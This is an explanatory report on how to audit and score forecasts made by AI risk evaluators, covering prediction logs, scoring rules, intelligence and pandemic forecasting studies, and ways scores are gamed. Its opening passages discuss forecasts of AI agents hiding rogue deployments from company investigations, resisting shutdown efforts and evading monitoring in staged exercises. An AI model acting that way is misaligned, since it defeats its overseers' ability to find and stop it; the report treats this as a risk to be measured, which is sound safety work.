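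The wording soon changed to "more robust rogue deployments will become substantially more plausible in the coming months" in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The first version instead predicted how robust a plausible deployment would be. The two versions probably amount to the same warning, but a strict auditor would need to test them differently.

METR also concluded in the *Progress Report* that agents in early 2026 could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or make one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. A forecaster in May could therefore have written either of the entries below. The 70% probabilities, dates and thresholds are illustrative and do not come from METR.

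| Field | Forecast about real conditions | Forecast about agents' abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At one or more of the four companies, agents could hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep it running despite a high-priority shutdown effort | In a staged exercise, a company's best model of December 2026 will keep a rogue deployment running for 72 hours in at least five more of 20 trials than its best model of March 2026 |
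| Probability | 70% | 70% |
| Models | The most capable internal models in December 2026 | The two named models, with the same tools |
| Safeguards | Whatever each company has in place in December | The company's March safeguards in every trial |
| Deadline | Assessment of conditions on 31 December 2026 | Trials using models available by 31 December 2026 |
| Settlement rule | True if most panel members think an attempt would have at least a 10% chance of success; void if fewer than three companies take part | True if the difference is five trials or more; void if either model is unavailable |
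| Who settles it | An outside panel that sees the evidence from the new assessment but not the forecast | A referee from another evaluator |

Both entries would give the same main reason, rapid progress in AI capabilities, and list each forecaster's probability. The judgements could lapse on 30 September unless the forecasters renewed them.

The forecast about real conditions is closer to what a government needs to know, but it depends on the panel's judgement and on companies' willingness to take part. It could also miss a substantial increase that stops short of either reference point. The forecast about the staged exercise is easier to settle. Two equally capable models would produce a gap of five trials in the predicted direction less than one time in ten. METR has already run a similar exercise, in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and played an AI trying to evade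 monitoring. But success against old safeguards in an exercise doesn't show that a rogue deployment would survive in the company's current systems.

The entries can also have opposite results. If agents improve and companies strengthen their monitoring even faster, the forecast about abilities will come true and the forecast about real conditions will not. Someone defending the original sentence could then cite whichever result supported it. A forecaster who believes both claims should log both.

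### Recovering predictions from old prose

Auditors will also want to check reports written before the evaluator began keeping a log. They can use the method from Lehner's earlier study, in which readers inferred probabilities from the wording of published documents.

Stastny and Lehner used this method on 41 American intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014. They drew 99 questions from the reports, 71 of them precisely worded. They also put the questions on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where participants traded shares in outcomes using points instead of money. The price of a share served as the market's probability. Five experienced analysts served as readers, with at most four per question. For each question, they gave their own probability, then read the report and gave the probability it implied.

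The market was more accurate, with probabilities that were on average 0.30 away from the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), compared with 0.42 for those drawn from the reports. Newer information does not seem to explain the difference, because readers who took later events into account still did worse than the market, and the market's lead was smallest on questions posted longest after the report. Neither method did well. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering "0%" every time would have given an average error of about 0.18. This measure favors extreme answers, but the result still suggests that the probabilities from both the market and the reports were too high for unlikely events.

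The readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their answers differed by at least 50 percentage points. Stastny and Lehner suggest that when readers' answers vary widely, the text may contain no meaningful forecast.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that the study may have measured the readers rather than the reports. Because the readers gave their own opinions first, they could hardly put them aside when interpreting the text. Their own probabilities and those they attributed to the reports had a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The forecasts they made before reading the reports were also about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 for the readers and 0.188 for the market, against 0.252 for the probabilities they attributed to the reports. The Brier score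 is an average squared error, so lower is better. Mandel concludes that the study does not show whether the market beat the reports.

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, reply that some correlation is inevitable. If someone guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies a website's forecast, the two lists will correlate because both show warmer summers, even though the guesses did not influence the copying. To allow for this, they compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' opinions, which could not have biased those interpretations. The average correlation was 0.26, against 0.43 with the reader's own opinions. The difference between the squared correlations suggests that readers' own views account for roughly 12% of the variation in their interpretations.

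This is a good answer to the claim that readers mostly reported their own views, though with five readers the 12% is very approximate. Lehner and Stastny's other reply is less helpful to an auditor. They argue that vague prose has no true probability behind it, so they were measuring reports as readers understood them. That is a fair test of what a report led its clients to expect, but a poor test of its authors' judgement, since they may have had the right odds in mind and expressed them badly.

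An auditor of old AI reports should use readers who have not given their own forecasts, preferably at least five per passage. The readers should not know the outcomes, so they may have to come from outside the field. The auditor should publish the spread of their answers as well as the average, and classify a passage as unscorable when the spread is very wide. Separate reviewers should check that each question matches the original text. In Stastny and Lehner's example, the original text warned of widespread violence in a country, but the question was whether two named groups would fight. Widespread violence could occur without those groups ever fighting, so a "no" to the question would not refute the warning.

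The same method has a simpler use in new reports. Lehner and Stastny suggest that authors test their drafts on readers before publication, and make the wording more precise if readers infer different probabilities from the ones intended.

### Do numbers give false precision?

Many analysts dislike numerical probabilities because readers tend to mistake a figure such as 70% for the result of formal statistics, as analysts have told Lehner and Stastny. The British yardstick uses words to avoid this impression, since most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data.

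*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, began adding percentages to some reports in January 1976 to show how likely their forecasts were. They also added letters from A to C to show their confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. The agency dropped the letters and kept the percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years more. By the time the practice ended, its main supporters had left. Some analysts thought the percentages implied more precision than their hunches deserved, and one also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track whether its judgements proved accurate. Without that record, nobody could show whether events forecast at 70% happened more often than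 events forecast at 60%.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise probabilities contain information that wider bands lose. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions about world politics, all from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider band and measured how much the Brier score worsened. A forecast of 72%, for example, became 67.5% under the American government's seven bands, about 83% with three equal bands, and 75% with two. If the extra detail in the original numbers had been meaningless, removing it would not have worsened the score.

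Grouping forecasts into bands made them less accurate, by an amount that depended greatly on the number of bands. The seven official bands worsened the average score by only 0.7%. Three bands, roughly equivalent to low, medium and high confidence, worsened it by 11.8%, and two bands by 31.4%. The effect was larger for the project's "superforecasters", the top 2% of forecasters each year. Seven bands worsened their scores by 6.1% on average, and three bands by 236%. These percentages are large partly because their errors were low to begin with, and the typical loss of accuracy from three bands was lower, at 55%.

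These results support stating probabilities as numbers, but not with unlimited precision. For most forecasters, the official bands lose very little as long as readers interpret the words as intended. The study assumes they do, because it converts every word to the middle of its band. Misunderstanding may be the larger danger in practice. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took that as favourable.

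The study also has limits as a guide for AI evaluators. It did not randomly assign forecasters to use words or numbers, and forecasts were made an average of only 76 days before their questions closed. When ordinary forecasters gave probabilities near 0 or 100%, rounding to seven equal bands slightly improved the typical score but worsened the average. An evaluator who writes 0.1% instead of 1% for a catastrophe therefore claims a skill that this study does not establish. The log should still include the number and how the evaluator reached it, so that the auditor can check such claims together over many cases.

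### Sealing sensitive predictions

Some predictions are too sensitive to publish immediately. A forecast that criminals will exploit a particular weakness could help them find it, and companies may share information with an evaluator only in confidence. An evaluator that withholds a prediction can still prove later what it predicted.

The evaluator first runs the complete entry through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which converts a text of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to write a second text with the same one. The evaluator publishes the fingerprint and keeps the entry secret. When it later releases the entry, anyone can run the same function on it and compare the fingerprints.

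If an entry is short, an outsider who guessed its wording could try every probability from 0 to 100% until one produced the same fingerprint. To prevent this, the evaluator adds a long random string to the entry before computing the fingerprint, and keeps the string secret until it reveals the entry.

The date also needs independent proof. The evaluator can print the fingerprint in a newspaper or send it to a time-stamping service, which signs it together with the current time. Either method shows that the entry existed by that date.

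An evaluator can still cheat with sealed predictions by choosing which ones to open. It could seal one entry giving an attack a 90% chance and another giving it 10%, then open only the one that looks better. Numbering all the entries and announcing an opening date for each makes this much harder. An auditor can hold copies in case the evaluator loses the text or the random string, and can give the worst possible score to any entry the evaluator refuses to open on time. If an entry must stay secret past its opening date, an auditor with security clearance can check it privately and publish only the score.

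## Scoring the predictions

Once a referee has settled the entries in a prediction log, an auditor can turn them into a score. The auditor needs a formula that gives a forecaster more credit for 90% than for 60% if the event happens, and a larger penalty if it doesn't. Counting right and wrong answers is not enough, because a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event doesn't happen.

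### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A 75% forecast scores 0.0625 (0.25 squared) if the event happens and 0.5625 (0.75 squared) if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared gap for the event to the squared gap for its absence, which doubles every score, so a 75% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.125. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses this doubled scale, so anyone comparing published scores should check which scale each one uses.

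The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is again better. The 75% forecast scores 0.29 if the event happens and 1.39 if it doesn't.

Under both formulas, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If an evaluator believes that an event has probability p but reports q, its expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. The expected logarithmic score, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call scores with this property "proper".

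Some reasonable-looking formulas are not proper, including the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome that Stastny and Lehner reported. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance can expect an average gap of 0.42 by writing 30%, but only 0.30 by writing 0%. If a government paid an institute by that measure, the institute would have a reason to report 0% for every danger it thought less likely than not.

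The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for probabilities near 0 and 100%. If the true chance of an event is 5% and the evaluator states 1%, the mistake adds 0.0016 to its expected Brier score, the same as stating 50% when the true chance is 54%. On the logarithmic score, the first mistake adds about 13 times as much as the second. If an evaluator gives 0% to an event that then happens, its logarithmic score is infinite, but its Brier score is 1, only slightly worse than the 0.98 it would have got for stating 1%.

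The logarithmic score therefore suits claims about small chances of great harm, which are the most important claims AI evaluators make. But one careless forecast can outweigh hundreds of good ones. An auditor could publish both scores and reject forecasts of exactly 0 or 100%.

### Splitting the Brier score

A poor Brier score may come from badly chosen probabilities, an inability to tell cases apart, or unpredictable events. The auditor separates these causes by grouping the forecasts by stated probability and calculating three quantities, one for each cause.

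The Brier score equals calibration minus discrimination plus difficulty. Calibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all the forecasts, and zero is best. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way, and higher is better. The difficulty of the questions is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, which peaks at 0.25 when half the events happen.

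Suppose an institute has 100 settled claims. It gave 60 of them a 10% chance, and 9 of those came true. It gave the other 40 a 70% chance, and 24 came true.

| Stated probability | Claims | Happened | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from overall 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 9 (15%) | 0.0025 | 0.0324 |
| 70% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0.0100 | 0.0729 |
| All (averages weighted by claims) | 100 | 33 (33%) | 0.0055 | 0.0486 |

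The difficulty term is 0.33 × 0.67, or 0.2211, so the institute's score is 0.0055 − 0.0486 + 0.2211 = 0.178. A forecaster who always gave the base rate of 33% would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, and would score 0.2211. The institute's score is about 19.5% better than that.

This comparison is demanding because nobody knew beforehand that the base rate would be 33%. A rival forecast that used the previous year's rate of, say, 25% would have scored 0.2275.

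The split also helps the institute decide what to work on. Perfect calibration, with forecasts of 15% and 60% instead of 10% and 70%, would have improved its score only to 0.1725. Most of the remaining error comes from cases the institute could not tell apart, and it needs better evidence about each model to distinguish them.

Other forecasters have the opposite problem and are too optimistic. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the leaders of medical trials gave their own trials an average 59.6% chance of achieving the main result, and 43.3% did. Their Brier score was 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. Their optimism hid useful information in the forecasts, because in a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the successful one would have had the higher forecast about 77% of the time.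 They were much worse at predicting whether their trials would close on time, scoring 0.52 when a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored 0.14. AI developers who write risk reports on their own models may be prone to the same optimism.

### The Canadian studies

Researchers in Canada have spent roughly a decade scoring their government's intelligence forecasts. The work began with Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the government's strategic analysis unit. His analysts had to match each verbal probability to one of nine numbers: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 or 100%. Only internal versions of the reports included the numbers. Mandel recalls in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that Barnes was already tracking how the forecasts turned out when they met, and Mandel offered to do the statistics.

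Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, started from 3,881 judgements that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had numerical probabilities. Two experts from outside the analysts' division looked up what had happened and found a clear outcome for 1,562. Excluding team forecasts and incomplete records left 1,514. The experts agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both judged.

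The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, which is calibration (0.016) minus discrimination (0.182) plus difficulty (0.240). That was 69% better than the score from always forecasting the base rate. About 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%, and the analysts seldom chose probabilities near the middle of the scale. Differences between their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. Mandel thinks the two studies differ in too many ways for a quick explanation of that gap.

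Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, scoring 95.1% against 90.9% on a measure where 50% is chance. The trial leaders scored 77% on the same measure. Analysts scored 96.6% on easier forecasts and 91.3% on harder ones. Discrimination did not differ significantly with a forecast's importance or time frame.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. The result on hard questions was surprising, because people in most experiments are overconfident about them. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious when they have to defend their work to sceptical managers and clients. This is plausible, but all 15 analysts worked under that pressure, so the study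 had no comparison group.

Mandel and Barnes then tried to correct the underconfidence by pushing each probability f towards 0% or 100% with the formula fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ). The best value of a was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. By their measure, the forecasts' deviation from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A cruder version, which moved forecasts along the division's own scale (e.g. from 75% to 90%), reduced the deviation to 4.6 points. The overall Brier score fell proportionally less, from 0.074 to about 0.060, because calibration was already good.

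AI evaluators should not copy this correction. Mandel and Barnes chose it using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They advise other organisations to study their own forecasts first. The cruder version also turns 10% into 0% and 90% into 100%, so an institute that used it would tell ministers that a danger it had estimated at 10% could not happen.

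Analysts elsewhere had not recorded numerical probabilities, so Mandel and Barnes (2017) converted their verbal ones into numbers for a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They extracted 3,622 forecasts but could code only 2,013, largely because the rest were worded too imprecisely. The coded forecasts again had very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence.

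The researchers also tested whether easy topics explained the good results. Forecasts in the reports' key judgements were as accurate as the forecasts overall, and near-certain forecasts, which ought to be the easiest, discriminated no better than less certain ones. Even when the researchers gave all 1,609 uncodable forecasts a probability of 50%, the full set did much better than several strategies based on guessing.

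In their 2021 review of the programme, Mandel and Irwin found that the forecasts were highly accurate but underconfident, whether or not the analysts had recorded numbers. They also reanalysed the data and found that accuracy drops substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of the verbal terms. The good scores therefore apply to what the analysts meant, and a minister who read only the words may have received much worse advice.

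These results come from one country, and the most detailed come from a single division. Barnes had led that division and helped classify its forecasts by difficulty and importance, although outsiders judged the outcomes. Others can check the work because the Canadian government has published the *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026) dataset, with the outcome and Brier score of each forecast.

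The analysts also chose which questions to answer, and many were easy. In one forecast, they gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The difficulty term does not correct for easy questions, because it depends only on how often the forecast statements come true, which changes with their wording.

For example, a forecaster gives each of 200 countries a 5% chance of a coup, and ten have one. The forecasts match the base rate but show no discrimination, because they are the same for every country. If the forecaster rewords half of them as "there will be no coup", at 95%, and five of the coups fall in that half, the Brier score is still 0.0475. But half of the statements are now true, so a constant forecast at the new base rate of 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster appears to do 81% better than this baseline without having learned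 anything about coups.

The forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied used both kinds of wording, so some of the 76% may reflect phrasing more than foresight. An auditor of AI evaluators can avoid this by rewriting every claim as a change from the status quo before scoring it.

Evidence from a second country is less encouraging. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, scored 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces. The trainees' Brier score was 0.185, slightly better than the 0.21 they would have got by always forecasting the base rate. Their forecasts explained 24% of the variation in outcomes. In the 25 reports where they called the chances roughly even, the event happened only 28% of the time. The trainees were on a four-week course and could use only open sources, so experienced staff might well do better.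 Still, an AI institute should not assume that its record resembles the Canadian one.

### Why rare disasters defeat simple scoring

The Canadian scores are informative because hundreds of the forecast events happened and hundreds did not. But AI evaluators' most serious warnings concern events that may never happen, or may happen only once.

Suppose an institute gives each of thirty model releases a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and none does. If the releases are independent and the risk is 1% each time, the chance of a clean record is 0.99^30, or 74%. If the risk is 5% each time, the chance is still 21%. A clean record is therefore only about 3.4 times as likely under the institute's estimate as under one five times as high.

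The auditor can also use thirty releases without a disaster to put an upper bound on the risk. If the risk were about 10% per release, such a record would occur only one time in twenty, so the usual 95% upper bound is about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 such releases.

Until something goes wrong, the institute that gives the lowest risk estimates gets the best Brier score, even if those estimates are reckless. An institute that gave every release a 0% risk would score a perfect 0, compared with 0.0001 for one that said 1% and 0.0025 for one that said 5%. If one of the thirty releases led to a disaster, the order would reverse, but the scores would be almost equal, at 0.0333, 0.0328 and 0.0325 respectively.

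The logarithmic score would at least identify the institute that said 0% as wrong, since its score would be infinite. The other two would still score close together, at 0.163 for 1% and 0.149 for 5%. No formula can fix this, because one disaster in thirty releases is only about one and a half times as likely at a 5% risk as at 1%, which is weak evidence about which institute is right. Even if 1% is correct for every release, there is a 26% chance of at least one disaster in thirty, so a disaster would not prove the institute that said 1% wrong.

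### Learning before a disaster happens

Auditors can get more evidence by scoring events that come earlier and happen more often. An institute worried about AI-assisted attacks could forecast whether outsiders will get around a model's safeguards within a month of release, or whether criminals will be caught trying to use the model. OpenAI has already forecast how often its models will misbehave. If an institute expects a given kind of safeguard failure after 20% of releases, thirty releases should produce about six. Twelve or more would occur only about one time in a hundred if the institute were right, so an auditor could detect a serious error within a year or two.

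But an evaluator may predict minor failures well and disasters badly. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) compares specialists' and generalists' forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, of rare changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. This is some reason to trust an evaluator's long-range forecasts more if its short-range forecasts on the same subject have beaten those of non-specialists. The finding doesn't justify trusting an evaluator's forecasts about biological weapons because it has predicted cyberattacks well.

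Independent bodies can also forecast the same events. If one evaluator puts the risk of a release at 0.1% and another at 5%, the auditor knows before anything happens that at least one of them is badly wrong. The two evaluators can then look for the assumption behind the difference. *Long range subjective probability* similarly proposes that rival schools of thought jointly choose questions they disagree about and stake their reputations on the answers. Matching forecasts are less informative, because evaluators who use the same tests and talk to the same developers may share the same mistake.

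For comparisons like these to be fair, the groups must forecast the same questions on the same dates, and their individual forecasts must be combined in similar ways. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* rejects the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, and attributes part of the gap to the Good Judgment Project's better method of pooling its members' forecasts.

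Comparing two evaluators also takes many questions. If events happen 10% of the time, an evaluator that always says 10% will score 0.01 better on average than one that always says 20%. Chance would often hide a difference that small until both had answered about 140 independent questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI forecasters that can detect differences of 0.004, using 1,417 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. A government institute won't have that many questions about serious AI risks, but it could build up a few hundred about lesser events.

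A third approach is to score each step of the argument behind a risk estimate. An institute might arrive at a 1% risk by multiplying a 50% chance that someone defeats the safeguards, a 20% chance that this person then attempts an attack, and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. Testers can check the first estimate within weeks, and police records may eventually help check the second. If testers defeat the safeguards on nearly every model, the institute should almost double its estimate of the risk.

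Small errors compound in such a chain. If the true figure for each step is twice the institute's estimate, the overall risk is 8% rather than 1%. The chain also covers only the routes to disaster that the institute thought of, so the estimate for every step could be accurate while the danger comes from a route it missed. The auditor should therefore report scores for the steps separately, without presenting them as a test of the overall estimate.

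### How evaluators can game a score

Correlated predictions make a track record look like stronger evidence than it is. If twenty models use the same safeguard, a single method of defeating it could make twenty forecasts wrong at once. If nobody finds such a method, the institute gets credit for twenty successes. One hundred forecasts whose outcomes have an average correlation of only 0.1 contain about as much information about the institute's overall accuracy as nine independent ones. An auditor should group forecasts that depend on the same cause and publish the number of groups. Mandel and Barnes took a first step by counting a repeated judgement only once. Liptay and colleagues built their larger test partly because the earlier version had only 299 questions, which were easy and correlated.

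Easy questions can improve a score even more. If the institute with the score of 0.178 adds 100 claims that each give a 1% chance to something nobody expected, and none of those things happen, its Brier score falls to 0.089. Comparing the score with the base rate does not fix this, because the institute's lead over that baseline also rises, from 19.5% to 35%. Scoring easy and hard claims separately solves the problem, as does comparing the institute with a rival that answered the same questions.

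An institute can also make its record look better by leaving awkward claims unsettled. Mandel and Barnes checked for this by coding unknown outcomes as 0.5 and partial ones as 0.25 or 0.75, which worsened the score in their 2014 study from 0.074 to 0.090. But coding an outcome as 0.5 limits the penalty to 0.25, so this check can't reveal whether the unsettled cases include many confident errors.

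A stricter check is to calculate the best and worst possible scores. If the same institute had another 20 claims at 10% that nobody could settle, its overall score would be 0.15 if none of the events had happened and 0.28 if all of them had. Readers could not rely on the 0.178 with a range that wide.

The score also depends on which version of a forecast is used. An evaluator could give an event 10% for eleven months, raise it to 95% when the news breaks, and ask the auditor to score the last figure. Scoring the first figure prevents this, and averaging the scores for every day the forecast was open gives some credit for updating early. Scoring errors need not be deliberate. WorldMonitor, a service that publishes AI-generated forecasts about politics and economics, promised that judged forecasts would keep their original probabilities. In October 2026 it disclosed that it had scored some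 of them on later probabilities and counted some twice.

Even a proper score can encourage dishonesty if only the winner gets a reward. For example, two institutes might both believe an event has a 60% chance while competing for a contract that goes to whichever scores better. If the first honestly states 60%, the second has a 60% chance of winning by stating 70%, although this worsens its own expected score. A government that wants honest probabilities should publish each institute's score over many questions and avoid awarding contracts by rank.

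## Judging warnings that change what happens

Unlike weather forecasts, safety warnings can change the outcome they predict, because people issue them so that somebody will act. Suppose an institute estimates a 60% chance of a serious attack within a year if a developer releases a model unchanged. The developer adds a safeguard before release, and no attack follows. An auditor who ignored the safeguard would give the institute a Brier score of 0.36, the same as if the developer had released the model unchanged and no attack had followed. Under this method, an institute's record would look worse the more often it persuaded developers to prevent attacks.

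The institute can't count the year without an attack as a success either. If the risk with the safeguard was 10%, a year without an attack was 90% likely, whether the risk without it was 60% or 15%. The outcome is some evidence about the risk with the safeguard but almost none about the risk without it.

Epidemiologists faced this problem throughout the COVID-19 pandemic because governments and the public reacted to their projections. Epidemiologists' attempts to evaluate those projections are the best available guide to scoring warnings that people acted on.

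### Forecasts, scenarios and worst cases

| Statement | What it claims | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | What will happen, including how people will react | Score it against the outcome |
| Scenario | What would happen if stated assumptions held | Check the assumptions, then score the projection only where they roughly held |
| Worst case | A level the outcome is unlikely to exceed | Count how often outcomes exceed it over many cases |

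A warning to a developer usually contains two scenarios, one in which the developer acts and one in which it doesn't.

Worst cases are hard to test unless somebody says how unlikely they are. Graham Medley, who chaired the British government's pandemic modelling group, told PoliticsHome in *Why is Covid modelling so controversial* that the top of its range was always worse than what happened, by design. He feared that ministers would complain that nobody had told them how bad things could get. But outcomes should sometimes exceed a worst case that is meant to have a one-in-twenty chance of being too low. There is a 36% chance that none of twenty independent outcomes would exceed such a worst case, so that result would be unremarkable. For sixty outcomes the chance is only 5%, and an auditor who saw that result could reasonably conclude that the worst cases were too extreme.

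### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), a well-known projection of the Covid-19 pandemic. The team simulated people who lived in households and met others at school, at work and in the community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and that 0.9% of infected people would die. If nobody did anything to slow the virus, they projected that 81% of people would catch it, and that about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Most of the British figure follows from multiplication, since 0.9% of 81% of 65 million people is about 470,000.

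Ferguson and colleagues called this scenario unlikely and thought people would very likely change their behaviour without orders. They projected about 250,000 British deaths under the best policy for slowing the epidemic without stopping it. For policies that aimed to stop it, they projected between 5,600 and 120,000 deaths over two years, depending on the measures, how easily the virus spread and how early the restrictions started.

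Britain's death toll passed 150,000 in January 2022, which is higher than every estimate for stopping the epidemic and far below 510,000. This comparison doesn't test any of the estimates, because the government did not switch restrictions on and off by the report's rule, and vaccines and more transmissible variants arrived within the two years. An auditor can still check the model's inputs, such as the 0.9% fatality rate, or rerun the model with the contact patterns that actually occurred.

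Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell (2025), in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, tried a different check by applying a later statistical method to London's case data up to 20 March 2020. They estimated that infections were already falling before the lockdown of 23 March. They accept that people may have changed their behaviour in anticipation, but think the model may also have been wrong. Their result is evidence against any claim that only a legal lockdown could have turned the epidemic around in London, but only weak evidence against the 510,000 figure, which was based on the assumption that nobody would change their behaviour.

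The warning was reasonable when Ferguson and colleagues made it. They expected demand for intensive care to reach eight times capacity even under the best policy for slowing the spread. If that estimate had been four times too high, hospitals would still have run out of intensive care beds.

Other researchers were asking experts at the time for forecasts that allowed for whatever governments and the public might do. In a survey on 16 March, reported in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the experts' combined forecast gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 American deaths by the end of 2020. Anyone can score that forecast against the recorded total, which was 336,802.

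### Did pandemic forecasting fail?

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues argued in 2020 that COVID-19 forecasting had failed. The causes they listed, as quoted in *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance*, include poor data, wrong assumptions, "group-think and bandwagon effects", and selective reporting.

*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* responds to similar criticism from Vikram Patel of Harvard. It points out that the highest predicted death tolls assumed no intervention, and that a frightening prediction can change behaviour enough to keep it from coming true. It concedes that modellers could have said plainly that the worst case would never occur. Nassim Taleb, who studies extreme risks, and two colleagues answered Ioannidis by arguing that single-number forecasts are a poor basis for judging diseases whose death tolls can vary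 enormously, and that governments should prepare for the extremes.

The modellers' reply is right about scenarios like Report 9's 510,000 deaths, but it would excuse any overestimate if nobody checked whether behaviour had really changed. Ioannidis himself wrote in March 2020 that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1% of the population caught the virus and 0.3% of those infected died. This was also a scenario, so critics who mocked it as a failed forecast made the same mistake that others made about Report 9. Judging whether forecasting failed requires looking at actual forecasts, and several groups scored millions of them.

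### The forecast hubs

Starting in April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from research teams in a common format, covering the next one to four weeks, and combined them into a single forecast. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 27 models' forecasts of deaths up to October 2021. Two-thirds of the models beat a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at their latest level, and the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. For models that also forecast further ahead, errors at 20 weeks were three to five times as large as at one week.

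*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the European hub's first year of forecasts, which began in March 2021 and covered 32 countries. The combined forecast did better than 83% of the individual models' forecasts for cases and 91% for deaths. Its case forecasts became less accurate between one and four weeks ahead, but its death forecasts stayed about as accurate. Deaths are easier to forecast over a few weeks because most of the people who will die in that time have already caught the virus.

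Cases were also much harder to forecast in the United States. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than a forecast of no change. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. As cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half the outcomes fell inside ranges that should have contained 95% of them. Ioannidis was therefore partly right, since case forecasts were least reliable when governments most needed them, but "failed" is too strong for the death forecasts.

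Short-term forecasts also reduce the problem of warnings that change the outcome, because a new restriction takes time to affect the figures. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead for this reason. A follow-up, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, found that many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead in early 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable.

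### The autumn 2020 scenarios

On 31 October 2020 Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, presented graphs of possible winter deaths at the press conference announcing England's second lockdown. One curve, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, rose to about 4,000 deaths a day. The government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) labelled the curves as scenarios that assumed no changes in policy or behaviour, "not predictions or forecasts".

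Because of the lockdown, nobody could test the projected winter peak. But the curves were already at least three weeks old, so their first weeks could be compared with actual deaths. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, made this comparison for 1 November, when deaths were averaging just over 200 a day. The 4,000-a-day curve had projected 1,000 for that date. By their reading of the graph, the other three models had projected about 486, 266 and 234.

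New local restrictions in October may have saved some lives, but they can't explain most of the fivefold error, because two models that made the same assumption were nearly right. The most alarming curve was therefore a poor basis for a warning by the time the public saw it, though the general warning of a rising epidemic did not depend on it.

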